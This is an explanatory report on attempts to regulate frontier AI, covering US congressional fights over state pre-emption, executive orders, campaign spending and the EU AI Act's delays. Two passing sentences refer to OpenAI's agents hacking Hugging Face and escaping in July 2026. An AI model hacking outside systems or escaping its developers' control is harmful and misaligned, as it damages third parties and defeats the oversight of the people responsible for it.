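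Cruz negotiated a compromise with Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who campaigns for children's safety online. It cut the moratorium to five years and exempted state laws on children's safety and on the use of people's images. But it would still have stopped states from burdening the use of AI. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warned that lawsuits over what counted as a burden could create a new patchwork. Blackburn withdrew within 24 hours. Andrews, in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*, quotes her reason: "This body has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology". She added that the states had passed such laws.

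On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Cruz, who had proposed it, voted to remove it, and only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it.

That tally exaggerates how many senators opposed pre-emption. If every Democrat voted against the moratorium, four Republicans were enough to defeat it, as Obsolete calculated before the vote. After Blackburn withdrew, senators who liked the idea had little to gain by publicly defending a measure that was bound to fail. This may be why Republican leaders kept returning to pre-emption.

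The proposal the Senate rejected would have limited AI rules, so in this case the conflict between federal and state power protected safety laws, including the one California passed that September.

### Executive orders and a second attempt

Later in 2025 the White House pressed for another moratorium, and Republican leaders considered adding it to the annual defence bill. John Thune of South Dakota, the Senate majority leader, was doubtful. Senators objected that a moratorium would infringe states' rights and that Congress should write national rules before stopping states from writing their own, according to the Washington Examiner's *Thune casts doubt on AI moratorium pushed by White House*. Republican leaders left the moratorium out of the bill.

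In December 2025 President Trump acted without Congress by signing an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot repeal a state law, so the states' laws remained in force unless a court struck them down.

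The White House went back to Congress in March 2026 with a framework for legislation. In the *Warner Statement on the White House's AI Legislative Framework* (2026), the Democratic senator Mark Warner said that the framework took some steps in the right direction but lacked substance. He also objected that it revived the threat of pre-emption after the 99 to 1 defeat.

Another executive order, in June 2026, set up voluntary federal reviews of frontier models before their release. By August, Warner and four Democratic colleagues were complaining that the standards for these reviews were opaque (*Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). More than two dozen advocates from the left and right also asked the administration to publish its review framework (LaCasse, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, 2026).

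### The House draft of June 2026

Days after the June order, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have applied to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, requiring them to publish a safety framework explaining how they judge and manage catastrophic risks, defined as foreseeable and material risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. It would also have required audits.

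The draft's duties resembled California's, but its maximum fine was much higher. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, while the draft's was $1 million a day, so a developer that broke the safety rules for 30 days could have owed $30 million.

In exchange, the draft would have overridden, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. It would have left in place state laws on how people use AI. For example, a state could still have punished an employer for using a biased hiring program, but it could not have made the program's developer publish a summary of its training data, as California does. According to Roll Call, Trahan's office said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" and that state attorneys general would keep the authority to enforce the new federal standards.

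Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said that the draft turned a minimum standard into a "federal ceiling". His group had already run advertisements in Trahan's home state. The industry group NetChoice generally supported the effort but objected to its "aggressive auditing regime", ArcaMax reported.

In June the states would have lost fairly little under this draft, because the federal duties were close to those already in state law. A month later OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and California legislators began to want stricter rules on development, which the draft would have blocked. It would have frozen state law for three years, a long time in a field that changes this quickly. However, a federal law could have brought audits sooner than California will.

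Obernolte and Trahan later introduced the part on audits and transparency as a bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Meanwhile, Blackburn was working with the White House on a package that combined limited pre-emption with protections for children and artists (FGS Global, 2026). Although she had blocked the moratorium, she was evidently willing to accept some pre-emption if she got enough in return. Trump met her and Cruz but did not give the package his final endorsement, according to IAPP.

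When Semafor asked Cantwell whether Congress could pass anything that year, she answered, "It's June."

### The Senate talks of September 2026

The most promising negotiations were between Thune, Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Thune and Klobuchar had got an AI bill through committee in the previous Congress. Before the August recess, Cruz cancelled a markup, the meeting at which a committee amends and votes on bills, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. On 30 July, Klobuchar promised to advance the bill with Thune "immediately" after the recess, according to *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor* (Whitford, 2026).

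In early September the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, warning that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The warning gave the talks new urgency. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that the three senators' bill was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027 and might appear the following week.

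Nobody published a text, but aides and lobbyists described its main terms to Reuters. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported that a duty of care would require companies to design their most advanced models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe. States could no longer enforce their own laws on certain risks, such as AI that helps someone design a biological weapon, but this restriction was much narrower than the moratorium of 2025. Three days later, Rozen (2026), in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, added that the commerce secretary could also demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test a company's products.

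The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have. Much depends on whether the government or the courts act first. If an agency can block a model and the company then has to sue, a 90-day case keeps the model off the market for 90 days, even if the company wins. If the government has to persuade a judge first, the model may be in use throughout the case. Letting the agency act first better protects the public from a dangerous model, while requiring a judge's approval first better protects a company from a mistaken or vindictive official.

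According to Stan, the main dispute was over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. Cantwell wanted scientists at the national laboratories to check whether the strongest models could help with cyberattacks or with biological or nuclear weapons. When Cruz described the bill on X, he mentioned only biological and nuclear threats. If he meant that list to be complete, the bill would not have covered that summer's hack.

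Cantwell had given feedback to the three negotiators but was not one of them. She opposed a light-touch law and would not accept pre-emption if the federal standard was too weak. Gold reported on 11 September that her public comments had reopened the disagreement over how far the bill should go.

Trump then cast doubt on the value of the negotiations by suggesting, on 14 September, that he would not sign new AI rules because existing powers were enough. He had called the issue a "hoax", and posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) also quotes Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, who said that AI companies "can self-regulate". He argued against a moratorium on AI development, which nobody in the Thune talks was proposing, saying that it would cost the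 country its lead over China.

Congress also had little time, since the House planned to sit for only one week before the election on 3 November and the Senate for three. By 29 September the talks had stalled, and Cruz told Everett and Gold that he was "frustrated" by the lack of a bipartisan agreement.

### Warner's request for unanimous consent

A major bill usually takes days of Senate time for debate, amendments and a vote to end any filibuster. Unanimous consent lets the Senate skip these steps, and many uncontroversial bills pass this way. According to Belmore, the Senate passed two other Warner bills in the same week, one on health care cybersecurity and one on customer service at the tax agency.

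Warner asked for the same treatment for his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with power to set enforceable technical standards. Frontier developers would have had to write safety plans and give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would have had 30 days to report an incident, twice as long as in California, or 72 hours if it posed an imminent threat to national security.

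Warner told the Senate that he had made the bill "as pared down as possible" and that every member he had spoken to agreed on the need to act. He argued that if Congress failed on safety, it might never get to jobs, liability or national security.

Cruz said he shared the concern about safety, but objected that the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority. He wanted a role for "independent judges". He insisted that a federal standard must deal with the patchwork of state laws, and presented AI as an economic and ideological race with China. He said that Congress should not legislate "hastily or in a closed manner".

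Cruz's complaint about haste was reasonable. The bill didn't yet have a number, and Warner wanted the Senate to create a powerful regulator without voting on any amendments. But Cruz's own committee, which could have examined the bill, had held no markup. He had also been less concerned about procedure in 2025, when Cantwell and her Democratic colleagues asked for a markup of the budget provisions that included his moratorium.

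Cruz's objection kept the Senate from passing the bill by unanimous consent, but Thune could still have scheduled a debate, and 60 senators could have ended a filibuster. Warner probably expected an objection, since Cruz was negotiating a rival bill, and Warner's request at least made Cruz explain himself in public. Even if Cruz had not objected, the bill would very probably have failed, because it still needed to pass the House, where Johnson saw no need for a law, and then get Trump's signature.

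### The White House Accord

On the same day, Trump and the heads of several technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the administration uses "Super Intelligence" as its name for all AI, not specifically for machines that outperform people.

The accord is voluntary. A joint statement released that day made every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely" and set out specific steps. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

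One advantage of the accord is its speed. Even if the Senate had passed Warner's bill in September, the new board was unlikely to have been operating by the end of the year. All six companies also face the same deadlines, which slightly reduces the fear that a careful company will fall behind its rivals. However, each company hires its own auditor and can choose a lenient one. It must also hire the auditor a month before the standards for internal controls are due. Warner's board could have set binding standards.

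Opponents of a law could also cite the accord. When reporters asked Johnson about legislation that day, he praised the industry's statement of principles and promised only that Congress would "continue to assess and further deliberate", Roll Call reported.

### After the November elections

House plans revised since the elections would let states keep laws stronger than the federal one, making the federal law a floor instead of a ceiling in the terms of the table above. This change should win over some of the safety groups and Democrats who disliked the June draft, but it also removes most of what a national developer would gain from the law and much of what Cruz wanted.

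Committees are also disputing which of them should lead. Before the elections, Bill Foster of Illinois and Ted Lieu of California led an effort by House Democrats to prepare a select committee on AI, with power to compel testimony, in case the party won control of the chamber. LaCasse noted that they could have trouble winning over Democrats on the committees that already oversee parts of AI policy. Any bill that has not passed by early January 2027 expires with the old Congress, and its sponsors have to start again.

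### Party, states, committees or companies

Party rivalry explains the failures of 2024 better than those of 2026. In 2024 Cruz and a few other Republicans kept several bipartisan AI bills out of larger legislation, although industry supported them. One would have given the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, a legal basis. Axios (2024) reported that Cruz saw the bills as an extension of President Biden's approach to regulation. Less than two years later, Obernolte's draft proposed a legal basis for the same institute under a new name, a change that is hard to explain without party politics.

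By September 2026, however, Republicans disagreed among themselves. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Hawley wanted mandatory testing and was pressing congressional leaders for a vote on his joint bill with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. Tillis rejected Trump's word "hoax" but wanted regulation to start with the industry. Thune was writing a bill that Trump seemed unwilling to sign. Democrats were divided too. Trahan accepted pre-emption, Cantwell would accept it only with a strong standard, and Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, planned a bill to ban superintelligence.

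The president's opposition was a larger obstacle than the division between the parties. A president's opposition is usually enough to stop a bill, because overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. No AI safety bill had close to that much support. Trump's backing did not guarantee passage either, as is often the case with presidents. According to Cruz, Trump had called the Blackburn compromise "a terrific agreement" the day before it collapsed.

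The conflict between federal and state power clearly defeated the moratorium in 2025. Its role in 2026 is less certain, because the three senators wanted to override state laws only on certain risks and seem to have argued more about testing. The conflict still made every bargain harder, because Cruz would not support a federal standard that left the patchwork of state laws in place, and Cantwell would not give up state laws for a weak standard. Any disagreement about how strict the standard should be therefore also involved whether it should override state laws.

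A dispute between committees is the least visible of these causes. The proposals did place the new powers in different departments:

| Proposal | Department | Main requirement or power |
|---|---|---|
| Obernolte and Trahan | Commerce | Published safety frameworks and independent audits |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar | Commerce, with a role for federal courts | Duty of care, and a power to block unsafe models |
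| Warner | Commerce, through a new board | Enforceable standards and early access to models |
| Hawley and Blumenthal | Energy | Mandatory tests before release |
| Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican | Homeland Security | "Kill switches", and a power to order shutdowns |

Cruz objected to giving the Commerce Department too much authority, although his committee oversees it, and Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, preferred the Energy Department's laboratories. Committees gain influence when the departments they oversee get new powers, so both were arguing against their committee's interest. This suggests that they meant what they said, although Cantwell's state does have a national laboratory. Leaving Cantwell out of the negotiations was probably a bigger mistake than choosing the wrong department, since her support could have brought other Democrats along.

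Companies had less control over the outcome than their critics often suppose. The trade group TechNet backed the compromise moratorium in 2025, but the Senate removed it almost unanimously. By September 2026 OpenAI was lobbying for mandatory federal safety rules, though it had an interest in them because a single federal standard might spare it stricter state laws. The best evidence that a company delayed the Senate bill concerns Anthropic. The three senators had nearly agreed on a bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to a Punchbowl report relayed by Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close*. Anthropic wanted mandatory public disclosure of risks and objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to stop companies' activities. The first demand would have made the bill stricter and the second weaker. The account relies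 on anonymous sources and doesn't explain why the senators still had no agreement two months later.

### A law that passed

The same Congress did pass one law on AI. The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI, and requires online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a complaint. Steptoe (2026) lists Cruz and María Elvira Salazar, a Florida Republican, as its sponsors. Klobuchar was Cruz's Democratic partner in the Senate. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent and the House by 409 votes to 2. Trump signed it on 19 May 2025, six weeks before the Senate rejected Cruz's moratorium.

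Cruz and Klobuchar got a law passed together despite the hostility between their parties. The bill needed every senator's consent, and none objected, even though free-speech groups warned that platforms would remove lawful images to be safe.

The act differed from the frontier safety bills in several ways. It addressed harm to identifiable victims, and legislators did not have to agree about what future AI might do. It left state laws in place and created no new agency. It required platforms, rather than the companies that train models, to remove material. Trump also supported it.

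One law is not enough to show which of these differences mattered most, but a later bill adds a little evidence. In April 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act, which aims to protect children from AI chatbots, according to *Warner Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children* (2026). Senators of both parties were willing to regulate AI products directly, at least in committee, when the harm was familiar and the victims were children. Warner's safety bill also seems to have left state laws in place, but it proposed a new regulator for risks that the president called a hoax.

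## Parties, public opinion and campaign money

In Congress, the senators who fought over AI safety bills in 2026 disagreed as much within their parties as between them. Regulating business usually divides the left from the right, and speeches from other countries fit that pattern better, at least on AI and jobs.

### AI and work in 33 parliaments

For *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected 1,514,950 speeches that members of 33 national parliaments gave between January 2023 and April 2026. They searched the speeches for words about AI and automation in many languages, then used a language model to narrow the 19,411 matches to 5,317 that connected AI with work. They also used the model to classify whether each speaker described AI as a threat to workers, an opportunity or both, and which of four responses the speaker wanted. The model was not given the speaker's party.

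The researchers compared the model's answers with a person's coding of 538 speeches. The model and the person agreed on whether a speech concerned AI and work in 97.8% of cases. Agreement on the responses was somewhat lower but still good, with an F1 score of 0.88, where 1 is perfect.

| Response | Examples | Share of mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Enablement and investment | Support for firms, infrastructure | 55.2% |
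| Regulation and restriction | Workplace safeguards, limits on surveillance, moratoria | 21.8% |
| Training | Retraining, lessons in using AI | 20.6% |
| Compensation | Unemployment insurance, basic income | 2.3% |

Parties divide over AI along left-right lines, but only the radical left clearly prefers restriction. About nine in ten radical-left speeches with a clear view of AI called it a threat. In conservative, liberal, Christian democratic and radical-right parties, 80% to 86% of such speeches mentioned opportunities and about a third mentioned threats. This is surprising for the radical right, because workers whose jobs are exposed to automation are more likely to vote for it, but its politicians mostly talk about national competitiveness. Social democrats mentioned threats and opportunities about equally often but asked for measures to enable AI more than for regulation. Greens asked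 for the two about equally.

Parties in government also favoured enablement more than opposition parties did, after controlling for party family, country and year. This matters because governments usually write the bills. If taking office makes parties keener on AI, an opposition that promises strict rules may deliver weaker ones once it wins, even if no company lobbies it. But the study compared different parties of the same family rather than one party's speeches before and after an election, so the social democrats who get into government, for example, may have been friendlier to business all along.

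These findings are about AI and work, not AI safety in general. Over a third of what the speakers said about regulation concerned copyright and creative work. A conservative who welcomes AI in offices may still want it tested for whether it can help build a biological weapon. Even in 2026, AI and work took up less than 1% of parliamentary speech.

### What American voters want

Polls in the United States ask about regulation more directly and find smaller differences between the parties. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in October that 66% wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less. In September, *Trump and AI* (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters what they "prioritize most when it comes to AI", and 76% chose safety over innovation.

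| Answer | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants more regulation (Navigator Research) | 74% | 56% | 61% |
| AI is advancing too quickly (YouGov) | 71% | 59% | 66% |
| Puts safety before innovation (*Trump and AI*) | 80% | 77% | 73% |

The gap between Democrats and Republicans is 13 points at most. It was 24 points when the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,330 adults whether the government had done "too little". People could also use that question to criticise the government, which Republicans led at the time, so the result probably exaggerates the disagreement about AI itself.

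In September 2026 the polling firm Verasight found that 63% of Americans wanted AI to slow down and 5% wanted it to speed up. Other polls found similar results. In February, 63% of respondents in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) said AI was advancing "too quickly" and 2% said "too slowly". Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported corresponding figures of 64% and 8% from another poll in the autumn.

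Opinion seems to have shifted a lot since January 2024, when 47% preferred slowing AI development and 24% preferred speeding it up, according to Verasight's *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up* (2024). The survey first gave respondents an argument for each side, including that faster development would make economies richer. Unless the 2026 question did the same, the two results only roughly measure the shift.

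Question wording can also increase support for a proposal. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) found that 67% of 1,509 adults favoured pausing work on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks "until stronger regulations are in place", while 16% were opposed. The question attributed the idea to "some experts" and mentioned no drawbacks. But when a Fox News poll in December 2025 asked voters to choose between a careful approach and rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China, eight in ten still chose the careful approach.

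Voters agree much less about who should regulate. In the same Fox News poll, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. The two parties' voters differ little on pre-emption, which has badly divided Congress. In Politico's *Poll* (2026), 59% of Trump voters and 51% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters preferred federal rules when the choice was only between federal and state government. About a quarter of each group preferred state rules.

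The agreement may not last. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026 the figures were 44% and 56%, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026). Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden between the two surveys, so people may be judging AI partly by which president promotes it. Even so, 59% of Americans in the later survey wanted strict regulation, while 25% wanted minimal regulation.

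### How a popular measure fails

People can favour a rule without basing their vote on it. Political scientists call the importance that voters give an issue its salience. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that when salience is low, policy depends mainly on elites and institutions rather than on what the public wants. In January 2026, AI ranked 29th among 39 issues by importance to American voters, although it had risen more than any other issue (Blue Rose Research, 2026).

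In a district of 300,000 voters that matched Navigator Research's national figures, about 198,000 would want more AI regulation and 36,000 would want less. If one in a hundred supporters of more regulation would switch candidates over AI, the issue would shift 1,980 votes, or 0.7% of the total, which a legislator in a safe seat can ignore.

Opponents of a rule have more reason to act if they are few and the cost to each is large. Suppose that a safety law is worth $10 a year to each of 200 million adults and costs five companies $100 million each. The total benefit is $2 billion and the total cost is $500 million, so the law is worthwhile overall. But few people would lobby for $10, while each company could sensibly spend tens of millions of dollars to stop the law.

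Data centres are easier to restrict than frontier models, partly because their drawbacks are more local and visible. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November. Ballot measures also bypass the legislature, so no committee chair can hold them up, as one can with safety rules for frontier models in Congress.

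Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk came last in every demographic group. The test predates the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026, which may have changed the results, but its findings fit what Congress has managed to pass or advance. Frontier safety laws are popular, but few people will campaign for them.

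### Divisions inside the parties

The Republican party has a business wing that wants AI to grow quickly and a populist wing that distrusts large technology companies. Josh Hawley, the Missouri senator pressing for mandatory testing, belongs to the populist wing. Mike Rogers, the party's Senate candidate in Michigan, backed a one-year moratorium on new data centres. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, called it "disappointing" that a federal official had discouraged states from passing their own AI laws.

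Trump sides with the business wing, and many of his voters are unsure about that. In *Trump and AI*, 77% of Republicans approved of his job performance, but only 40% approved of his AI policy. Most Republicans who didn't approve of the policy were undecided rather than opposed, which leaves Republican legislators some room to disagree with him on AI.

On the Democratic side, Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium on new AI data centres in March 2026. Likely Democratic presidential candidates for 2028 avoided taking a position on Bernie Sanders's call to pause AI, according to Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026). Adam Carlson, a progressive pollster, told the outlet that this was "a big strategic error", because a Republican such as Vice President JD Vance might claim the issue first. The issue may still be open to either party,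 since Ortutay and Sanders found that few Americans thought either one was better at handling AI.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and take over in January 2027. Franzen (2026) concluded in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* that the victory gave them no single mandate on AI. They will control committees and investigations, but Trump can still veto bills. Democrats could previously blame the White House for inaction, but now they will have to agree on the text of a bill.

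### Two networks of donors

AI companies and investors spent heavily on the same elections, mostly through super PACs, which are committees that can raise and spend unlimited money but may not coordinate with candidates. They spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker cited in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

The money came mainly from two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one set of national rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

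Their largest fight was a Democratic congressional primary in Manhattan in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. The race took about two-fifths of the networks' spending on all primaries, according to an analysis by The Intercept summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* that Lasher rejected both companies in his victory speech and promised to regulate them.

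The networks spent far less on close races in November. These are some of the main ones:

| Race | Candidate and network | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Darline Graham (Republican), groups linked to Leading the Future | $4.8 million | Lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Pete Ricketts (Republican), Public First | $0.27 million | Won |
| Florida, 25th district | Jared Moskowitz (Democrat), Leading the Future | $0.26 million | Won |
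| Florida, 25th district | Scott Singer (Republican), Public First | $0.86 million | Lost |
| Montana, 1st district | Aaron Flint (Republican), Leading the Future | $0.59 million | Lost |

In Florida, the network that wants light regulation supported the Democrat, the one that wants stronger safeguards supported the Republican, and neither was simply helping a party.

### Did the spending change anything?

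The results give no evidence that the money won many votes. Public First outspent its rival in Manhattan and lost. In South Carolina, Graham's opponent used the support as a line of attack, with the nickname "Data Center Darline", and won by 4.4 points. In October OpenAI's Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Results alone cannot show what effect AI money had, though. Democrats took at least seven Senate seats from Republicans, so a Republican in a close race was at risk of losing with or without AI money. Graham might have lost by more without it. A fair test would compare similar candidates who did and didn't get this help.

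Win rates are even less informative, because a committee can choose candidates who are going to win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC. Fairshake's candidates won 91% of their races overall, including all 74 in which they were favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones (56%). Leading the Future also spent most of its general election money on safe seats.

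Backing candidates who are sure to win may still earn goodwill, and attacking one legislator may frighten others. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, describes punishing the sponsors of state AI rules as one of the industry's aims. A legislator who quietly drops a bill leaves no record, so this effect is hard to rule out. But it cannot have been very strong, because California legislators still introduced strict AI bills after the election, and the revised House plans left out a provision Leading the Future wanted, which would have overridden stricter state laws.

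There is better evidence that personal access to the president affected policy. Franzen cites a report that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, started the discussions behind the voluntary White House Accord and circulated language that became part of it. Brockman also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump, in 2025. He may have been rewarding a policy Trump already had rather than buying a new one. Still, a company that wants to stop a federal law gains more from the support of a president, who can veto it, than from the support of several House members.

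### Belief or business

Andreessen says that slowing AI would cause deaths, and his firm makes money if AI companies grow. Either motive would lead him to make the same donation, so it is impossible to tell from the donation which one matters more. The same is true of Anthropic, which warns of catastrophe but could also benefit from stronger rules, because it already does much of what they would require of its rivals.

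Commercial interest and belief in small government are distinguishable only when they lead to different positions, as they do on a federal override of state laws. A conservative who dislikes central government should be wary of an override, as many Republican governors are, while a company that sells the same model in fifty states has an obvious reason to want one. Leading the Future's demand for a national rulebook therefore looks more like commercial interest than belief in small government. The same interest may explain why Brockman funded a network that wants light regulation while OpenAI lobbied for mandatory federal rules, since either approach would give OpenAI a single national standard.

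Commercial interest explains politicians' positions less well. Right-wing parties favour enablement across the 33 parliaments, even though most of those countries have no company that builds frontier models. Their politicians may hope to attract investment, but American campaign money cannot explain what they say. Hawley's support for mandatory testing is also hard to trace to a donor, and his distrust of large technology companies is enough to explain it.

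## The European Union's AI Act and its postponed obligations

The European Union has the kind of broad AI law that the US Congress has failed to pass. Its AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, and its most extensive duties, those for high-risk uses of AI, were due to apply two years later. In July 2026, days before that date, the Union postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

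### How the Act works and who can change it

The Act mostly regulates what people use AI for, which is the approach Andrew Ng wanted in California. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices, such as social scoring and emotion recognition at work. High-risk uses include sorting job applications, marking exams, scoring borrowers and steering surgical robots. Limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, mainly have to disclose that they are AI, and everything else has almost no obligations.

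A company that sells a hiring program therefore has to check its training data for bias, manage the remaining risks, keep records and make sure a person can oversee the program. The Union postponed these protections, which AI ethics researchers have long asked for.

The Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose models. They don't fit the four levels, because the same model can mark exams and write birthday cards. Developers have to document their models, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. If a model took more than 10^25 calculations to train, a tenth of California's threshold, the law presumes that it poses "systemic" risks. Its developer also has to test it, reduce those risks and report serious incidents.

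Only the Commission, the Union's executive, can propose a change to the Act. The European Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the 27 governments sit, then have to accept the same text. Approval requires a majority of the votes cast in Parliament and the support of at least 15 governments representing 65% of the Union's population in the Council. A group of governments can block a text only if it has at least four members and represents more than 35% of the population.

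### The dispute over general-purpose models in 2023

The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and wrote almost nothing about general-purpose models. In June 2023, Parliament added duties for all developers of these models. By October, negotiators were close to a deal with stricter rules for the most powerful models, but France, Germany and Italy rejected it in November.

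In a joint paper, the three governments asked for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish model cards, with no penalties at first. The governments argued that the risks come from how people apply AI, so the law should continue to regulate uses. They also feared that untested rules would hold back European companies trying to catch up with American ones.

A weakness of the first argument is that a law covering only uses puts the duties on firms that build on somebody else's model, and most such firms in Europe are European. A small firm that builds a hiring program this way has to answer for the model's behaviour but cannot see how the developer trained it.

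The start-ups Mistral AI, in Paris, and Aleph Alpha, in Heidelberg, lobbied for the governments' position. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, advised Mistral and owned shares in it. President Macron also had his own reasons to want a French AI industry, so French policy was not simply Mistral's work. The company's interest and the government's views on regulation led to the same demand, and outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed.

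The three countries have about 47% of the Union's population, so they needed only one more government to block the Act. The European election due in June 2024 also strengthened their position, because a new Parliament might have taken months to resume the talks.

Negotiators reached a compromise on 8 December 2023. The rules stayed binding, but only models with systemic risks had to meet the safety duties. The threshold for systemic risk, 10^25 calculations in training, covered GPT-4 but none of the models Mistral had published by then. Open models were exempt from some of the paperwork, and developers could use a code of practice to show that they complied. All 27 governments endorsed the text in February 2024, and Parliament passed it in March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions.

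Parliament's text of June 2023 is evidence that the rules were diluted. The majority there had wanted every developer of a foundation model to have a duty to reduce foreseeable risks, and France, Germany and Italy narrowed that duty to a handful of companies. In late February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which also invested in it. This was awkward for anyone who had defended lighter rules as a way to keep Europe independent of American technology companies.

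### The code of practice

Thirteen independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting of the code, and about a thousand people took part. The code was due on 2 May 2025 and came out on 10 July, ten weeks late but three weeks before the duties for general-purpose models began to apply. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter concerns only models with systemic risks.

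By the start of August 2025, 26 companies had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta refused, and Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and called the copyright rules an overreach. None of the big Chinese developers had signed.

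xAI accepted the chapter on catastrophic risks and rejected the one that protects authors and artists, even though catastrophic risk is usually the harder subject in the American debates.

Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties it covers are legally binding, so Meta has to comply with the Act another way. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide revenue. For a company with revenue of $200 billion, the maximum fine would be $6 billion, which is 6,000 times the maximum for a violation of California's SB 53.

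### The missing standards

The duties for high-risk systems are written in general terms. Training data, for example, has to be "sufficiently representative", and a company training a system on 40,000 old job applications needs to know what that means in practice. Technical standards are supposed to provide that detail. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law.

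In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write technical standards for the Act by April 2025. They missed the deadline. Many governments were late in naming the authorities that would enforce the Act, and the Commission missed its own deadline of February 2026 for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk.

Most of the duties could still have applied on time. The maker of a hiring program assesses its own product, and without a standard it can choose its own methods, though this is expensive and the authorities may not agree with its choice. Biometric systems such as facial recognition are harder, because without a standard the Act requires an outside body to certify them, and the governments were also late in approving such bodies. Some makers could therefore have had no one to certify that they had met their legal duty.

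### Pressure to simplify

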